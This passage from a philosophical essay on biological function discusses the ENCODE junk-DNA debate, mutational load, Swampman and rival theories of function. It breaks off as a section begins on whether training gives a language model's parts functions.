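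Conservation doesn't show that selection favoured a piece of DNA when it first spread, either. Doolittle and Brunet imagine a gene whose product happens to neutralise a poison that nothing in the cell makes. Later another gene changes and begins to make the poison, which does no harm because the first gene's product neutralises it. From then on, losing the first gene would be harmful, so selection preserves it, although neutralising the poison isn't why it first spread. Doolittle and Brunet think philosophers have not considered such cases, but the recent-history theory seems to imply that neutralising the poison is the gene's function once selection has maintained the gene for doing so.

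### How many children a couple would need

Another argument against the 80 percent figure is based on harmful mutations. If more of the genome matters, more new mutations will be harmful, and parents will need more children to make up for those who die or fail to reproduce. Geneticists call the loss of fitness from these mutations the mutational load.

Galeota-Sprung, Sniegowski and Ewens (2020), in *Mutational Load and the Functional Fraction of the Human Genome*, provide the numbers for a simple version. A person has about 6.4 billion bases, counting the copies from both parents. Each base has about a 1.2 in 100 million chance of mutating per generation, so a child has about 77 new mutations. Suppose a mutation is harmless outside functional DNA and has a 40 percent chance of being harmful within it. If f is the functional share of the genome, then U, the average number of new harmful mutations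 per child, is about 32f, after some rounding.

In the traditional model, each harmful mutation independently lowers its carrier's chance of survival. In the long run, the average person's chance is e^−U times that of someone with no harmful mutations. This ratio doesn't depend on how harmful the mutations are, because milder ones do less damage to each carrier but stay in the population longer. If a child without harmful mutations would always survive, a couple needs 2e^U births, on average, for two children to reach adulthood.

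| Functional share of the genome | New harmful mutations per child | Births needed per couple | Fitness of the fittest person likely to exist, if the average is 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.64 | 3.8 | 1.3 |
| 5% | 1.6 | 9.9 | 1.6 |
| 10% | 3.2 | 49 | 1.9 |
| 25% | 8 | about 6,000 | 2.7 |
| 80% | 25.6 | about 260 billion | 6.0 |

The biologist Dan Graur used an argument of this kind in *An Upper Limit on the Functional Fraction of the Human Genome* (2017). According to Kever, in *New Limits to Functional Portion of Human Genome Reported*, Graur put the limit at 25 percent and thought the true figure was probably 10 to 15 percent. The limit depends heavily on the assumed rate of harmful mutation. Galeota-Sprung and colleagues report that Graur allowed at most 3.6 children per couple. With the values used here, that maximum would allow only about 2 percent of the genome to be functional.

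That result is too low to believe. If the 13 percent of the genome that looks conserved is functional, the same formula requires about 128 births per couple, but human populations persist with fewer. *Mutation load under additive fitness effects* describes a similar difficulty. One estimate of 2.2 harmful mutations per generation implies that each woman needs about 18 children, so the traditional model must be missing something.

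Galeota-Sprung and colleagues argue that the mistake is to compare everyone with a person who has no harmful mutations, since no such person will ever exist. Suppose 5 percent of the genome is functional and a harmful mutation inherited from only one parent lowers fitness by half a percent. The average person would carry about 320 harmful mutations, and the chance of carrying none would be about e^−320. Even the fittest of a billion people would carry about 230. That person would be only 1.6 times as fit as the average, so selection can remove harmful mutations without anyone having an implausible number of children. The last column of the table gives the same comparison for other functional shares. If 80 percent of the genome were functional, the fittest person would need to be about six times as fit as the average, which is high but not impossible.

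This depends on the mutations being mild. If each one did ten times as much harm, the factor of six would become roughly 300, and the load would again be a serious objection to the 80 percent figure. So geneticists can't use the argument to set a firm limit until they know more about how harmful typical mutations are. Galeota-Sprung and colleagues don't claim that the functional share is large, and the evidence from conservation suggests that it isn't.

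### Activity in DNA that never evolved

ENCODE's figure is limited as evidence of selected functions because useless DNA is often active too. Palazzo and Lee (2015), in *Non-coding RNA*, explain that RNA-making enzymes occasionally start transcribing any DNA they can reach, and that many random sequences can also attract the proteins that set off transcription.

Selection may not be strong enough to prevent this. In small populations, chance outweighs slight differences in fitness, and for most of our history humans have had an effective population of only about 10,000. (Effective population measures how strongly chance affects the inheritance of genes, and it is smaller than the number of people alive.) Palazzo and Lee cite a calculation about introns, stretches of RNA that cells cut out and discard. For a gene that keeps 30 RNA copies in each cell, an intron would have to be about 83,000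 bases long before the energy wasted on it had much effect on selection. They conclude that biologists should assume an unfamiliar RNA is junk until they have evidence that it isn't.

*We simply cannot go on being so vague about 'function'* (Doolittle 2018) describes a large survey of human tissues in which researchers found about 116,000 new RNAs that don't code for proteins but that they considered functional. They classed more than 30 million others as noise. The distinction was partly a matter of judgment. For example, they usually dismissed an RNA if it appeared in fewer than ten of almost 10,000 samples.

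A more direct test is to see what cells do with DNA that has no history of selection in them. The biologist Sean Eddy suggested in 2013 that someone should put a few million bases of random DNA into a human cell and repeat ENCODE's tests on it. Two studies published in 2024 came fairly close to this. Luthra, de Boer and colleagues, in *Regulatory activity is the default DNA state in eukaryotes*, found that yeast transcribed more than 99 percent of the bases in DNA that had not evolved to work in yeast. For human cells they relied on computer predictions, which suggested that random DNA would often have the chromatin signatures of regulatory DNA, though rarely the strongest ones. (Chromatin is DNA together with its histones and other proteins.)

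Camellato, Boeke and colleagues, in *Synthetic reversed sequences reveal default genomic states*, reversed the sequence of a human gene and its surroundings, about 101,000 bases in all. This kept many of its general chemical features but destroyed the information in it. Yeast cells transcribed the reversed DNA widely, but mouse embryonic stem cells didn't transcribe it at all and packed it into a type of chromatin that represses genes.

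The yeast results show that activity alone is poor evidence of selection. The mouse result is a reason for caution in applying this to people, since a mammalian cell may silence meaningless DNA by default. If so, the extensive transcription of the human genome needs some other explanation, such as old virus-like sequences that still attract the cell's machinery. But the mouse experiment tested only one stretch of DNA in one type of cell. ENCODE's 2012 definition of function also counted repressive histone marks, so a silent, backwards gene could still have qualified.

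### What DNA does and why it is there

In *Distinguishing between "Function" and "Effect" in Genome Biology*, Doolittle, Brunet and colleagues (2014) argue that ENCODE confused causal roles with selected effects. The belief that most of our DNA is junk is about selection. Junk DNA may be transcribed or have proteins attached to it, as long as it isn't there because these activities help people survive and reproduce. A survey of activity therefore can't refute the belief.

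Graur and others also objected to the inference behind the survey. Cells transcribe functional genes, but it doesn't follow that all the DNA they transcribe is functional. They borrow a comparison with a car that hits a pedestrian. The bonnet injures the pedestrian and the pedestrian dents the bonnet, but nobody would call either effect a function.

Doolittle and Brunet suggest asking three questions about any stretch of DNA. Does it have a detectable effect? Does the effect now help the organism survive or reproduce? Did past selection for that effect cause the DNA to be there or to have its present sequence? They say ENCODE addressed only the first.

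In *Reply to Brunet and Doolittle* (2014), the project's scientists accept the distinction but argue that medicine needs more than selected effects, because variation in both kinds of DNA can affect human traits and disease. Huntington's disease, an example from their critics' own papers, illustrates this. Too many repeats of a short DNA sequence cause it, so a doctor needs to know what the repeats do, even though selection never favoured them for causing disease.

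Kellis and colleagues give an example from the haemoglobin genes. People make one form of haemoglobin before birth and another as adults. A stretch of DNA near these genes helps switch off the fetal form when a protein called BCL11A attaches to it. This stretch shows almost no conservation across mammals, partly because only primates silence the fetal genes in this way. A researcher who looked only for sequences shared by all mammals would probably miss it. Yet it matters to medicine, because fetal haemoglobin can partly make up for faulty adult haemoglobin in sickle-cell disease.

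This is a convincing defence of mapping DNA that doesn't look conserved. It doesn't support the 80 percent figure, though, because the haemoglobin researchers detected an attached protein and also found out what effect it had.

### Would Cummins count it?

ENCODE's 2012 definition of function is looser than the causal-role theory that critics usually say it relied on. Cummins required a part's activity to help explain some capacity of a larger system, and a biochemical signature alone doesn't meet that requirement. For example, the protein GATA1 attaches to some sites that help turn on genes in developing red blood cells, and its attachment there helps explain how the cells develop. Kellis and colleagues report that it also attaches to many other sites with no detectable effect on any gene. ENCODE's definition counts both kinds of site as functional, but on Cummins's theory the second kind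 has no function unless someone can say what it contributes to.

A defender of ENCODE could make the activity relevant by choosing to explain the genome's capacity to produce a great deal of RNA, since every transcribed stretch contributes to it. But this analysis does badly on Cummins's tests, for the same reasons as an analysis that explains the body's noise by the noise of its organs.

Doolittle and colleagues call effects of this kind "mere effects". Their examples include the temperature at which DNA's strands separate, the colour of blood, and the colonies that some bacteria form in a laboratory dish but not in nature. They criticize ENCODE for using an extremely loose version of the causal-role theory. It would be fairer to Cummins to say that the 2012 definition wasn't a version of his theory at all. The 2020 definition is much closer to his theory because it requires activities to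 play a part in regulating genes or the genome.

### A concept for each field

Most philosophers of biology now accept some form of function pluralism, and the ENCODE scientists appealed to it when they said that both selected effects and causal roles matter. Pluralism is attractive because biologists ask different questions about the same system. Davini (2022), in *Function Pluralism in Biology. An Open Problem*, describes how the body controls its temperature using receptors in the hypothalamus, a part of the brain, that detect blood temperature, and sweat glands that release sweat onto the skin. A physiologist can explain how these parts work together without asking how they evolved, but an evolutionary biologist might want to know why people have so many sweat glands.

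One proposal is to use the causal-role concept in fields such as physiology and molecular biology, and the selected-effects concept in evolutionary biology. Garson, in *How to be a function pluralist*, calls this between-discipline pluralism and lists Godfrey-Smith, Amundson and Lauder, and Griffiths among its supporters. Ecology gives it some support. Ecologists may say that a predator's function in a community is to limit the number of grazing animals. But local communities don't usually compete as wholes or have offspring that resemble them, so it is hard to see how selection could have given the predator that function.

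Garson rejects the proposal, drawing on Neander's argument that physiologists rely on selected effects even when they don't mention them. No two bodies are exactly alike, so a physiologist describes a body in which every part works properly. Someone with blocked sweat glands is therefore no counterexample to the claim that sweat glands release sweat. If "properly" means "as selection favoured", the description depends on selection. A causal-role theorist could reply, like Rubner, that the physiologist is describing what sweat glands typically do, though epidemics remain a problem for that reply.

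Garson's main argument is that selection also takes place within an animal's lifetime. In the 1960s, Torsten Wiesel and David Hubel studied kittens that had lost the sight of one eye at birth. Many neurons in a kitten's visual cortex normally respond to both eyes, but in these kittens most came to respond only to the good one. The inactive connections seem to have been lost because they had active rivals. Kittens raised in the dark for their first few months can use neither eye, yet they keep the normal proportion of neurons that respond to both. Garson concludes that the surviving connections have the function of carrying visual information, because doing so is why they survived.

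Antibodies are another of his examples. The immune system produces an enormous variety of them and then multiplies those that fit a particular invader, so the past effects of those antibodies explain why there are so many of them. Neuroscientists and immunologists can therefore ask why something is there without using evolutionary biology. Some philosophers would say that the kitten's connections get their function from the evolved mechanism that sorts them, but that function would still depend on selection.

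Garson instead looks for both concepts in every field, a position called within-discipline pluralism. On his view, biologists use the selected-effects concept when they mean to explain why something is there or to say that it is failing to do its job, and the causal-role concept otherwise. This is more useful for understanding the ENCODE dispute. Much of the publicity presented the project's results as refuting a belief about selection, a claim molecular biologists could hardly have made if they always meant causal roles. But the project's maps can also help a medical researcher who only wants to know what a piece of DNA does.

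### The search for a single concept

Godfrey-Smith agrees that there are two concepts and thinks philosophers should stop trying to combine them. One of his examples is myelin, the fatty sheath around some nerve fibres. A biologist who says that myelin's function is to help signals travel efficiently over long distances might be explaining either why the myelin is there or how the brain performs complicated tasks.

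The two concepts can also conflict. Suppose a stretch of DNA normally limits how often cells divide, and a mutation in it makes a tumour grow. On Godfrey-Smith's view, contributing to that growth can be a causal-role function for someone studying the tumour, although it is a malfunction by the selected-effects standard.

Kitcher hoped to avoid this result with a single concept based on design, which can come from natural selection as well as from people. On his view, a part may have a function because selection favoured it, or because it helps the whole organism meet a demand imposed by selection, whatever the part's own history. Kitcher imagines moths whose wing pattern hides them from birds, though less well than other patterns that sometimes appear among them. The better patterns have had bad luck, such as arising where there were especially many birds, and so never spread. He thinks the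 common pattern still has the function of camouflage, because it helps the moths meet such a demand.

Kitcher's account gives an attractive answer about the genome. A leftover piece of a virus that now helps to control an important gene could have a function as soon as it began to help, but a useless RNA made only occasionally could not. The account also excludes the tumour's growth and rocks that happen to widen a river delta downstream, though Cummins's theory may count widening the delta as the rocks' function.

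Godfrey-Smith replies that the rocks contribute to the shape of the delta in the same sense that a part of the eye contributes to vision. The eye's parts were also selected, but that is a separate fact about them. He thinks Kitcher's account obscures the difference between a part that happens to help and one that is there because it helps. That difference matters for the genome because a viral sequence may have spread by copying itself long before it did anything useful for its host, in which case its present use can't explain how it got there.

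Griffiths connects the two concepts differently, defining proper functions by applying Cummins's kind of analysis to an organism's ancestors. Doolittle and colleagues similarly say that selection can favour a part only if it contributes something to the system that contains it. But the two concepts remain distinct, because many parts contribute to something without having been selected for doing so, and Griffiths himself accepts both concepts.

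Pluralism settles part of the ENCODE dispute. Once we separate the two concepts, "cells transcribe most of the genome" and "most of the genome is junk" can both be true. Doolittle suggests that biologists might drop the word "function" and say either what a piece of DNA does or why it is there. But we can't find out how much DNA belongs in each category by changing our terms. The geneticist John Mattick thinks many RNAs that don't code for proteins belong to a vast regulatory network, while sceptics think most are noise, and they would still disagree if they used the same definition of function. To find out who is right about a particular stretch of DNA, researchers have to delete or scramble it and see whether anything in the cell changes, and then whether that change affects how well the animal survives and reproduces.

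## The swamp creature with no ancestors: whether functions need a history

On the selected-effects theory, deleting a stretch of DNA can show what the DNA does but not, by itself, what it is for. Two parts could be identical and still differ in function if selection favoured the ancestors of only one. Complex organs almost never match without a shared history, so philosophers test this consequence with an imaginary case.

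The American philosopher Donald Davidson described the swamp creature in 1987, in a passage that Millikan quotes in *On Swampkinds*. Lightning strikes a dead tree in a swamp while Davidson is standing nearby. His body breaks up into its elements, and by coincidence the tree turns into an exact physical copy of him, made of different molecules. The copy, whom Davidson calls Swampman, moves into Davidson's house and seems to write philosophy articles, and nobody can tell the difference.

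Davidson was interested in Swampman's mind. He thought that Swampman couldn't recognise Davidson's friends, because he had never met them, and that the sounds he made meant nothing, at least until he had spent some time in the world. Swampman's heart pumps blood as well as Davidson's did, and he would die without it. But he has no ancestors whose hearts were selected for pumping, so on the selected-effects theory his heart has no function. On Cummins's theory its function is to pump blood, because pumping contributes to his circulatory system's capacity to carry oxygen.

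The selected-effects answer seems plainly wrong to many people. Suppose Swampman has a heart attack on his second day. A surgeon would treat him as she would have treated Davidson, and it would be odd for her to say that his heart had not malfunctioned.

### Why Millikan and Neander accept the result

Millikan's 1984 book already contained a double of this kind, formed by cosmic accident. She points out that Swampman lacks both a history of learning, which was Davidson's main concern, and an evolutionary history, which was hers. Hearts don't have to learn to pump, so only the missing ancestors matter here. She accepts that none of his organs works properly or improperly except relative to an observer's interests. She says that if his brain would make good soup for cannibals, making soup is as much its function as thinking.

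She considers whether this is only a quarrel about words. William James once described campers who argued about whether one of them had gone around a squirrel. The man had walked around its tree, but the squirrel had kept moving so that its belly always faced him. He had been to the north, east, south and west of it, but never behind it. Someone who has been on all four sides of an animal has usually been behind it too, so ordinary usage doesn't settle what to say when only the first is true. Hearts likewise usually have both the right history and the right abilities.

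Her answer depends on why the members of a kind resemble each other. A student who dissects one frog learns about frogs in general, because frogs inherit copies of their ancestors' genes and selection keeps removing harmful variations. Swampman resembles Davidson because the two have the same physical structure, so examining one is a good way to learn about the other. But nothing of this sort connects Swampman with people in general. Accidental creatures don't form a kind of their own either, since chance could just as well assemble an elephant or the Eiffel Tower.

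This is a good reason to expect no science of swamp creatures, but it is less clearly a reason to deny that Swampman's heart has a function. A doctor with Davidson's medical records could make excellent predictions about the heart, and Millikan grants that these predictions wouldn't succeed by luck. But the doctor couldn't tell from the records alone whether an unusual valve was a defect. The doctor would have to compare Swampman's heart with other people's, and on Millikan's view it doesn't belong in the same category as theirs.

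According to Millikan, Neander appealed to the fact that biologists define species by descent. By that definition Swampman isn't a human being, however much he looks like one. Millikan agrees that biologists define species this way but asks what difference it makes whether we follow them.

In her 1991 paper, Neander also answered the objection that if a species of lions came together by accident in a single day, it would seem strange to say that none of their organs had a function. In her reply, the lions have small flaps on their flanks, too weak for flight and of no other use. If the lions had ancestors, fossils might show whether the flaps were the remains of wings. Without ancestors, there seems to be no fact about whether the flaps are failed wings, failed cooling surfaces or nothing in particular. The example is convincing about parts that do nothing, but less so about the lions' hearts,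 because we can see what they contribute without knowing where they came from.

### The first useful mutation

Swampman will almost certainly never exist, so someone who wants a theory of actual organs can accept an odd verdict about him. The first organism with a useful mutation is harder to dismiss, because there have been many such organisms. On The Brains Blog, Hanzhe Dong and Gualtiero Piccinini give the example of a bacterium with a new mutation that lets it digest a new kind of sugar. They think it is counterintuitive to deny that this useful trait has a function just because selection hasn't yet had time to favour it.

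A useful mutation may not spread. Suppose an ordinary bacterium is equally likely to divide in two or to die first, and that the mutation raises the chance of dividing to 52.5 percent. Let q be the chance that the mutant's line eventually dies out. The line dies out if the first cell dies, or if it divides and both daughters' lines die out, so q = 0.475 + 0.525q². The smaller solution is 0.475/0.525, or about 0.905. So a mutation that gives its bearers a 5 percent advantage disappears about nine times in ten.

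Bigelow and Pargetter, in *Functions* (1987), would say that the mutation has a function in all ten cases. In nine of them it is unlucky, and in the tenth it survives because it has a function. On the selected-effects theory, it can't survive for that reason because it has no function until later. They see this as a serious loss because they want to explain a trait's evolution by the function it served.

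Critics of the selected-effects theory seem to overstate what it loses by denying that a new mutation has a function. A selected-effects theorist can still say that the mutation survived because it let the bacteria digest a sugar, and that explanation is no worse for leaving out the word "function". But the critics' view does reflect a real difference between this mutation and a lucky accident. A bacterium that escapes an antibiotic because a current carries it away has no better chance next time, while the mutant is better off whenever the sugar is there.

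### A present tendency to promote survival

Bigelow and Pargetter model functions on fitness. We can't tell how fit an animal is just by counting its offspring, because an accident may kill a very fit animal before it breeds. Fitness is a tendency, like the fragility of a glass that never breaks. On their propensity theory, a trait has a function when it gives an organism a tendency that improves its chances of survival in its natural habitat, so a bee's sting has a function even though most bees never use theirs.

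They also have their own version of Swampman, in which a world exactly like ours came into existence by chance five minutes ago. On the selected-effects theory, nothing in that world would have a biological function, but they think hearts there would still be for pumping and teeth for chewing.

Bigelow and Pargetter's theory must specify a habitat, because a thick coat that saves an animal's life in the Arctic could kill it in a desert. They admit that "natural habitat" is a vague term. When an environment changes suddenly, they say, we keep treating the old one as the natural habitat for a while, then switch to the new one at no definite moment. This vagueness matters little, since functions may well come and go gradually. A one-minute-old creature poses a harder problem because it has no usual surroundings. If we say that Swampman's natural habitat is wherever people normally live, we are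 already classing him with people.

The heart sound is the hardest case for Bigelow and Pargetter's theory. It now helps people survive because doctors listen to it, so the theory seems to imply that it has the function of alerting doctors. Bigelow and Pargetter agree that this seems wrong. They reply that the sound is an unavoidable by-product of pumping and would be there whether or not doctors listened. It helps the person survive but doesn't contribute to its own survival. They suggest that the theory could exclude automatic contributions of this kind, but they don't work out how.

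This would probably give the right answer about heart sounds, but it also brings the theory closer to its rival, because an effect would count as a function only if the trait's continued presence depended on it. Larry Wright wanted the same connection between what a trait does and why it is there, except that here the connection concerns the trait's future presence. The exclusion might also remove functions that Bigelow and Pargetter want to keep. If a useful trait is a by-product of something an animal can't live without, as the umbilicus may be in some snails, it too will be there whether or not it helps.

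The theory accounts well for malfunction when the fault lies elsewhere in the body. Bigelow and Pargetter treat the rest of a healthy body as an organ's natural habitat. If a patient's lungs have failed, a sound heart may no longer improve the patient's chances of survival, but it keeps its function because it would improve them if the lungs worked. A heart that can't pump at all, however, wouldn't help even in a healthy body. On a plain reading of the theory, it has no function, so it can't be malfunctioning.

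### Regular contributions to an organism's goals

Christopher Boorse, who used the leaking gas hose as a counterexample to Wright's theory, defined functions as contributions to goals. In his sense, an organism has a goal if it tends to adjust its behaviour to reach the same result when circumstances vary. The goals that mainly concern physiologists are survival and reproduction. A tumour that kills its host contributes to neither, so it has no function on Boorse's theory, although it passes Cummins's tests.

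To allow for malfunction, Boorse compared each organism with others of the same species, sex and age group. A part's normal function is the contribution that such parts typically make within this reference class. The class is this narrow because healthy members of a species differ by age and sex. A man who produces no milk isn't defective, and neither is a baby that can't walk. A heart that can't pump is defective because the hearts of nearly everyone of the same age and sex can.

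Boorse's theory could put Swampman in the reference class of men of Davidson's age if its members need only have similar bodies. If they must also belong to the same species by descent, he has no reference class. A useful mutation is also a difficulty for the theory when it first appears. The organism that has it belongs to a reference class, but the mutation's effect is not typical of that class, since no other member has the mutation.

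Dong and Piccinini defend a more recent theory, which Piccinini developed with Corey Maley. On this theory, a function is a regular contribution that a type of trait makes to organisms' goals, which are survival, development, reproduction and helping others. An organism's parts don't each have to be goal-directed in Boorse's sense. Dong and Piccinini object to older versions because being goal-directed seems neither necessary nor sufficient for having parts with functions.

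The word "regular" excludes accidents. Suppose a man gets a headache, goes out to buy painkillers and so escapes a bomb that destroys his office. The headache saved his life, but headaches don't have the function of saving people from bombs. Dong and Piccinini also require a part to work at the right rate in the right situation. During hard exercise, for example, blood goes to the muscles and digestion slows down. The gut isn't malfunctioning, because the body has more urgent needs.

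One case against requiring selection rests on new mutations and newly invented gadgets, which seem to have functions before any selection has occurred. It also rests on the claim that present contributions are enough to separate functions from side effects. Neurons produce both heat and electrical signals, for example, but only the signals contribute to the organism's goals by carrying information. The gadgets are weak evidence against Millikan, who gives them functions derived from their makers' intentions. The mutations are better evidence, but requiring contributions to be regular doesn't exclude every accidental benefit. In a country where every doctor has a stethoscope, heart sounds regularly contribute to survival by aiding diagnosis, though they are not usually considered a function of the heart.

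The list of goals also needs justification. Dong and Piccinini describe these as goals that populations of organisms must pursue to continue existing. That is true of survival and reproduction, although the two can conflict, as when Pacific salmon spawn and then die. It is less obviously true of helping members of other species, which they also include. A critic might suspect that the list is based on our judgments about functions, which it was supposed to explain.

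### When most of a species is ill

Boorse's theory, like Rubner's, has trouble with epidemics. Suppose an organ works in every member of a species until a disease disables it in 60 percent of each generation. If we count only the current generation, and "typical" means "in more than half", the organ has lost its normal function, so the 60 percent no longer qualify as abnormal, however ill they are.

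Boorse replied that we should count over a longer period. He pointed out that if the whole earth went dark for two days, nobody would conclude that seeing was no longer a normal human function. If we count the last T generations, all of the same size, and the disease has affected k of them, the share of animals with a working organ is 1 − 0.6k/T.

| Generations counted | Share with a working organ after 1 generation of disease | Share after 10 generations | Generations before the share falls below half |
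|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 40% | 1 |
| 10 | 94% | 40% | 9 |
| 100 | 99.4% | 94% | 84 |

Counting over more generations handles a short epidemic well, but in a long one it only postpones the point at which the disabled organ counts as normal. With a count of 100 generations, that happens in the 84th. This would be reasonable if the animals had by then found another way to live and no longer needed the organ to work, but not if the disease were still killing them. The percentages are the same in both cases, so counting can't distinguish them.

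The choice of reference class matters too. Suppose half the animals are old, and the disease disables the organ in 30 percent of the young and 90 percent of the old. The overall figure is still 60 percent. But if we count each age group of the current generation separately, the organ keeps its normal function in the young and loses it in the old, so the disease makes a young animal abnormal but not an old one.

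Bigelow and Pargetter's theory doesn't depend on this count, because it treats frequencies only as evidence of tendencies. The working organs in the other 40 percent have a function however rare they become. But the disabled organs seem to have none, so the disease has removed their function, when we wanted to say that it made them malfunction. The epidemic could also affect the functions of other organs, because Bigelow and Pargetter describe an organ's natural habitat as a healthy body of the type usual for the species. If most bodies are diseased, the healthy ones are no longer the usual ones.

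Piccinini's theory allows a different reply. Dong and Piccinini say that a failing heart still has the function of pumping because hearts in general contribute to survival, even if some do so inadequately. The 40 percent of organs that work might be enough to give the type its function, since a contribution can be regular without coming from a majority. Any theory has to make a similar allowance for sperm, since hardly any of them fertilise an egg. But Dong and Piccinini would still have to say how few working organs are enough.

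A selected-effects theorist doesn't have to choose a threshold. The organ keeps its function because of what it did for the animals' ancestors. Even on the recent-history theory, it keeps the function as long as animals with a working organ leave more offspring than those without one. If the animals adapt so well that the organ makes no difference, it will eventually become vestigial. This is the theory's best answer to the charge that history is irrelevant, but it doesn't work for Swampman.

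### Parts that keep themselves in being

Self-maintenance accounts, also called organisational accounts, base functions on how a living system maintains itself rather than on a list of goals. A living body constantly needs energy and materials to avoid breaking down, and its parts depend on each other for both. On Mossio and colleagues' account, pumping is the heart's function because it helps maintain the organised system that maintains the heart. They also require the system to have distinct parts that contribute to its maintenance in different ways. A candle flame keeps itself going by melting wax and drawing in air, but it has no functions on their account because it lacks such parts.

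On the organisational account, Swampman's heart has a function almost immediately, since within minutes it is beating only because it has kept him alive. A new mutation can have a function as soon as it contributes to the body that maintains it. Heart sounds also seem to have a function if a doctor hears a murmur and saves the patient, and therefore the heart. A defender could answer that doctors aren't part of the body's organisation. But people also depend on food and air from outside the body, so the defender has to explain why a doctor's help is different.

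Garson argued in 2017 that self-maintenance accounts assign functions too freely, because harmful conditions can also help to sustain themselves. In Boorse's example, a man's obesity keeps him from exercising, which keeps him obese. A defender can reply that the obesity doesn't help to maintain the rest of his body. That answers Boorse's example, but the reply is harder to apply to a condition that does both good and harm. Body fat, for instance, also stores energy that may keep someone alive through a famine.

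Marc Artiga and Manolo Martínez published a different objection in 2016. Some traits do nothing to maintain the organism that has them. A mother uses energy to make milk that feeds only her young, and a male's sperm don't keep him alive. Saborido, Mossio and Moreno had suggested that parents and offspring together form a larger system that maintains itself. Artiga and Martínez reply that this makes the account a version of the etiological theory. If a daughter can make milk because her mother's milk kept her alive, then an earlier trait's effects explain why the later one exists.

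This is a strong objection to the claim that self-maintenance provides an alternative to history, but it doesn't show that the account is false. The two theories still differ about a heart that has only just begun to keep its owner alive, since the self-maintenance account doesn't require ancestors.

Malfunction is less settled. Dong and Piccinini explain that, on these accounts, a part malfunctions when it fails to contribute appropriately to the body's maintenance, but it is unclear what counts as appropriate. When one kidney fails, the other can often do all the work, so the body maintains itself without the failed one. If only the body's present organisation matters, the failed kidney seems to have lost its function. To say that it is malfunctioning, we have to compare the body with its earlier state or with other bodies.

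### Whether "normal" brings history back

Hundertmark (2023), in *The Dilemma of Ahistorical Teleosemantics*, argues that such comparisons bring history back in. He is writing about theories that use present-day functions to explain what brain states represent. One is Bence Nanay's, on which a trait has the function of doing something if doing it would contribute to the organism's fitness. A heart that can't pump keeps its function on this theory, because pumping would help. (Nanay has to limit the possibilities that count, or a pig's ears might have the function of flight.)

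Theories of this kind depend on what a part would do in some set of conditions. Hundertmark asks which conditions count. If only the actual ones do, parts lose their functions too easily. An animal's visual system can't adjust to its surroundings in complete darkness, and an animal in a breeding programme may not be able to affect its own fitness at all. Yet an animal can still picture things in the dark, and it can still act in captivity.

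The alternative is to appeal to standard conditions. Sugar wrapped in cling film is still soluble, because cling film isn't part of the standard conditions for dissolving. Similarly, an eye could keep its function in the dark if standard conditions include light. But for an eye to work, the muscles, nerves and brain also have to be in order. Hundertmark thinks "in order" most plausibly means "as designed", and that design in organisms is a matter of past selection. Anyone who takes this option ends up with the selected-effects theory, which implies that Swampman's organs have no functions.

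The dilemma applies well to the propensity theory, since Bigelow and Pargetter rely on a "healthy" body and a "natural" habitat. But it doesn't prove that selection is the only source of standards. Boorse's standards come from counting, and although a count over 100 generations is a kind of history, it isn't a history of selection. Hundertmark thinks the most promising way out of the dilemma is to base functions on what types of parts do, as Piccinini does. He doubts that this helps with Swampman, and he notes Nanay's worry about how to sort parts into types. If types are defined by lines of descent, Swampman's heart doesn't belong to any type.

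In another 2023 proposal, Brandon Conley, whose work Dong and Piccinini welcome, tries to explain malfunction without any history. He argues that a failing heart retains some of the capacity that causal-role theorists care about. It can't pump well enough under ordinary conditions, but it might with medicine or surgery, which would improve the whole circulation. The heart's pumping therefore still helps to explain what the circulation can do and under what conditions. An ostrich's wing is different, because how the ostrich moves about doesn't depend on how well its wings could fly.

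This improves on saying that a failing heart has no function, and it works for Swampman as well as for anyone else. But it leaves open which conditions count as ordinary. Conley allows that statistics, selection or our own purposes might determine this in different contexts. We may therefore still need history to say that a part has fallen short, though not to say what it contributes.

### Selection as a filter

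In *Biological functions are causes, not effects*, García-Valdecasas and Deacon (2023) attack the selected-effects theory more directly. Like Cummins, they think natural selection only eliminates variants. Organisms do the physical work of staying alive and producing more offspring than can survive. Selection then acts on differences in how well their parts already perform, so García-Valdecasas and Deacon conclude that functions must come before selection.

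They support this with traits that selection eliminated. In Darwin's account of how the eye evolved, each simple eye was useful until a slightly better one replaced it. Selection eliminated the simple eyes even though they had a function. A selected-effects theorist can agree, since many of those eyes had replaced something worse. A harder case for the theorist would be a useful variant that appears at the same time as a better one and never spreads.

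Two of their other objections apply only to versions of the theory on which inheriting a trait is enough to give it a function. They point out that people reliably inherit the red colour of heart muscle, and that about a quarter of people have wisdom teeth that come through crooked or get stuck. Neither fact is a problem for Neander or Buller, who require a trait's effect to have helped the organism's ancestors.

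Critics also argue that selected-effects theory leads to a vicious regress. If today's hearts have a function because selection favoured earlier hearts, they say, those earlier hearts must have had a function too, and so on back. But the theory requires only that the earliest hearts pumped, not that they had a function. The regress would be a problem if only parts that already had functions could be selected, but no selected-effects theorist needs to claim that.

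García-Valdecasas and Deacon suggest defining function by the work an organism does, from moment to moment, against its tendency to break down. They compare this with an object's speed at an instant, which is definite even though we calculate it from distances covered over time. For example, a mammal's heat production can be measured against the rate at which its body loses heat. On this definition, Swampman's heart has a function from its first beat. But they present the proposal only as a sketch, and they don't yet explain why a heart that has stopped, and so does no work, ought to be working.

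### Describing a heart in the fewest words

In *Dialogue on What It Means For Something to Have A Function/Purpose*, an online discussion with Ramana and Steve, John proposes a less familiar account of purpose that doesn't depend on history. He suggests that a thing has a purpose if the shortest full description of it has the form "whatever best achieves this goal, within these limits". Suppose pieces of driftwood wash up in a loose pile and happen to fit together into a perfect sphere. Nobody chose them, but the shortest full description of the pile is that someone picked out the pieces to fit. Swampman's heart would have the purpose of pumping for the same reason. *Teleosemantics & Swampman* extends the idea to Swampman's thoughts, treating the aim of matching the world as a good explanation of them, and quotes the reply that nothing ever optimised them.

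In the dialogue, Steve wonders whether a short description can show that a heart is supposed to pump, or only that it closely resembles something built for pumping. The proposal might at least allow for defects. If the shortest description of a leaky heart is "a good pump, except for this valve", the leak is a departure from the goal in that description. The proposal would not help with the accidental lions' useless flaps unless describing them as poor wings took fewer words than describing their shape.

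## Language models: whether training gives their parts functions

Unlike Swampman, a language model has a history. Engineers train it to predict the next word of a text, and the training shapes what each of its components does. But this history isn't much like a heart's ancestry, because the model has no parents and need not have had rival models that did worse and disappeared.

Philosophers have taken up the question mainly to find out whether anything inside a language model represents the world, and can therefore misrepresent it, as the frog's signal might misrepresent a pellet. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, those who base representation on functions usually take a part's function to be whatever natural selection, or "some other similar process", favoured it for. On that view, whether a model's parts have functions depends largely on whether training is similar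 enough to natural selection.

### One network, nudged many times

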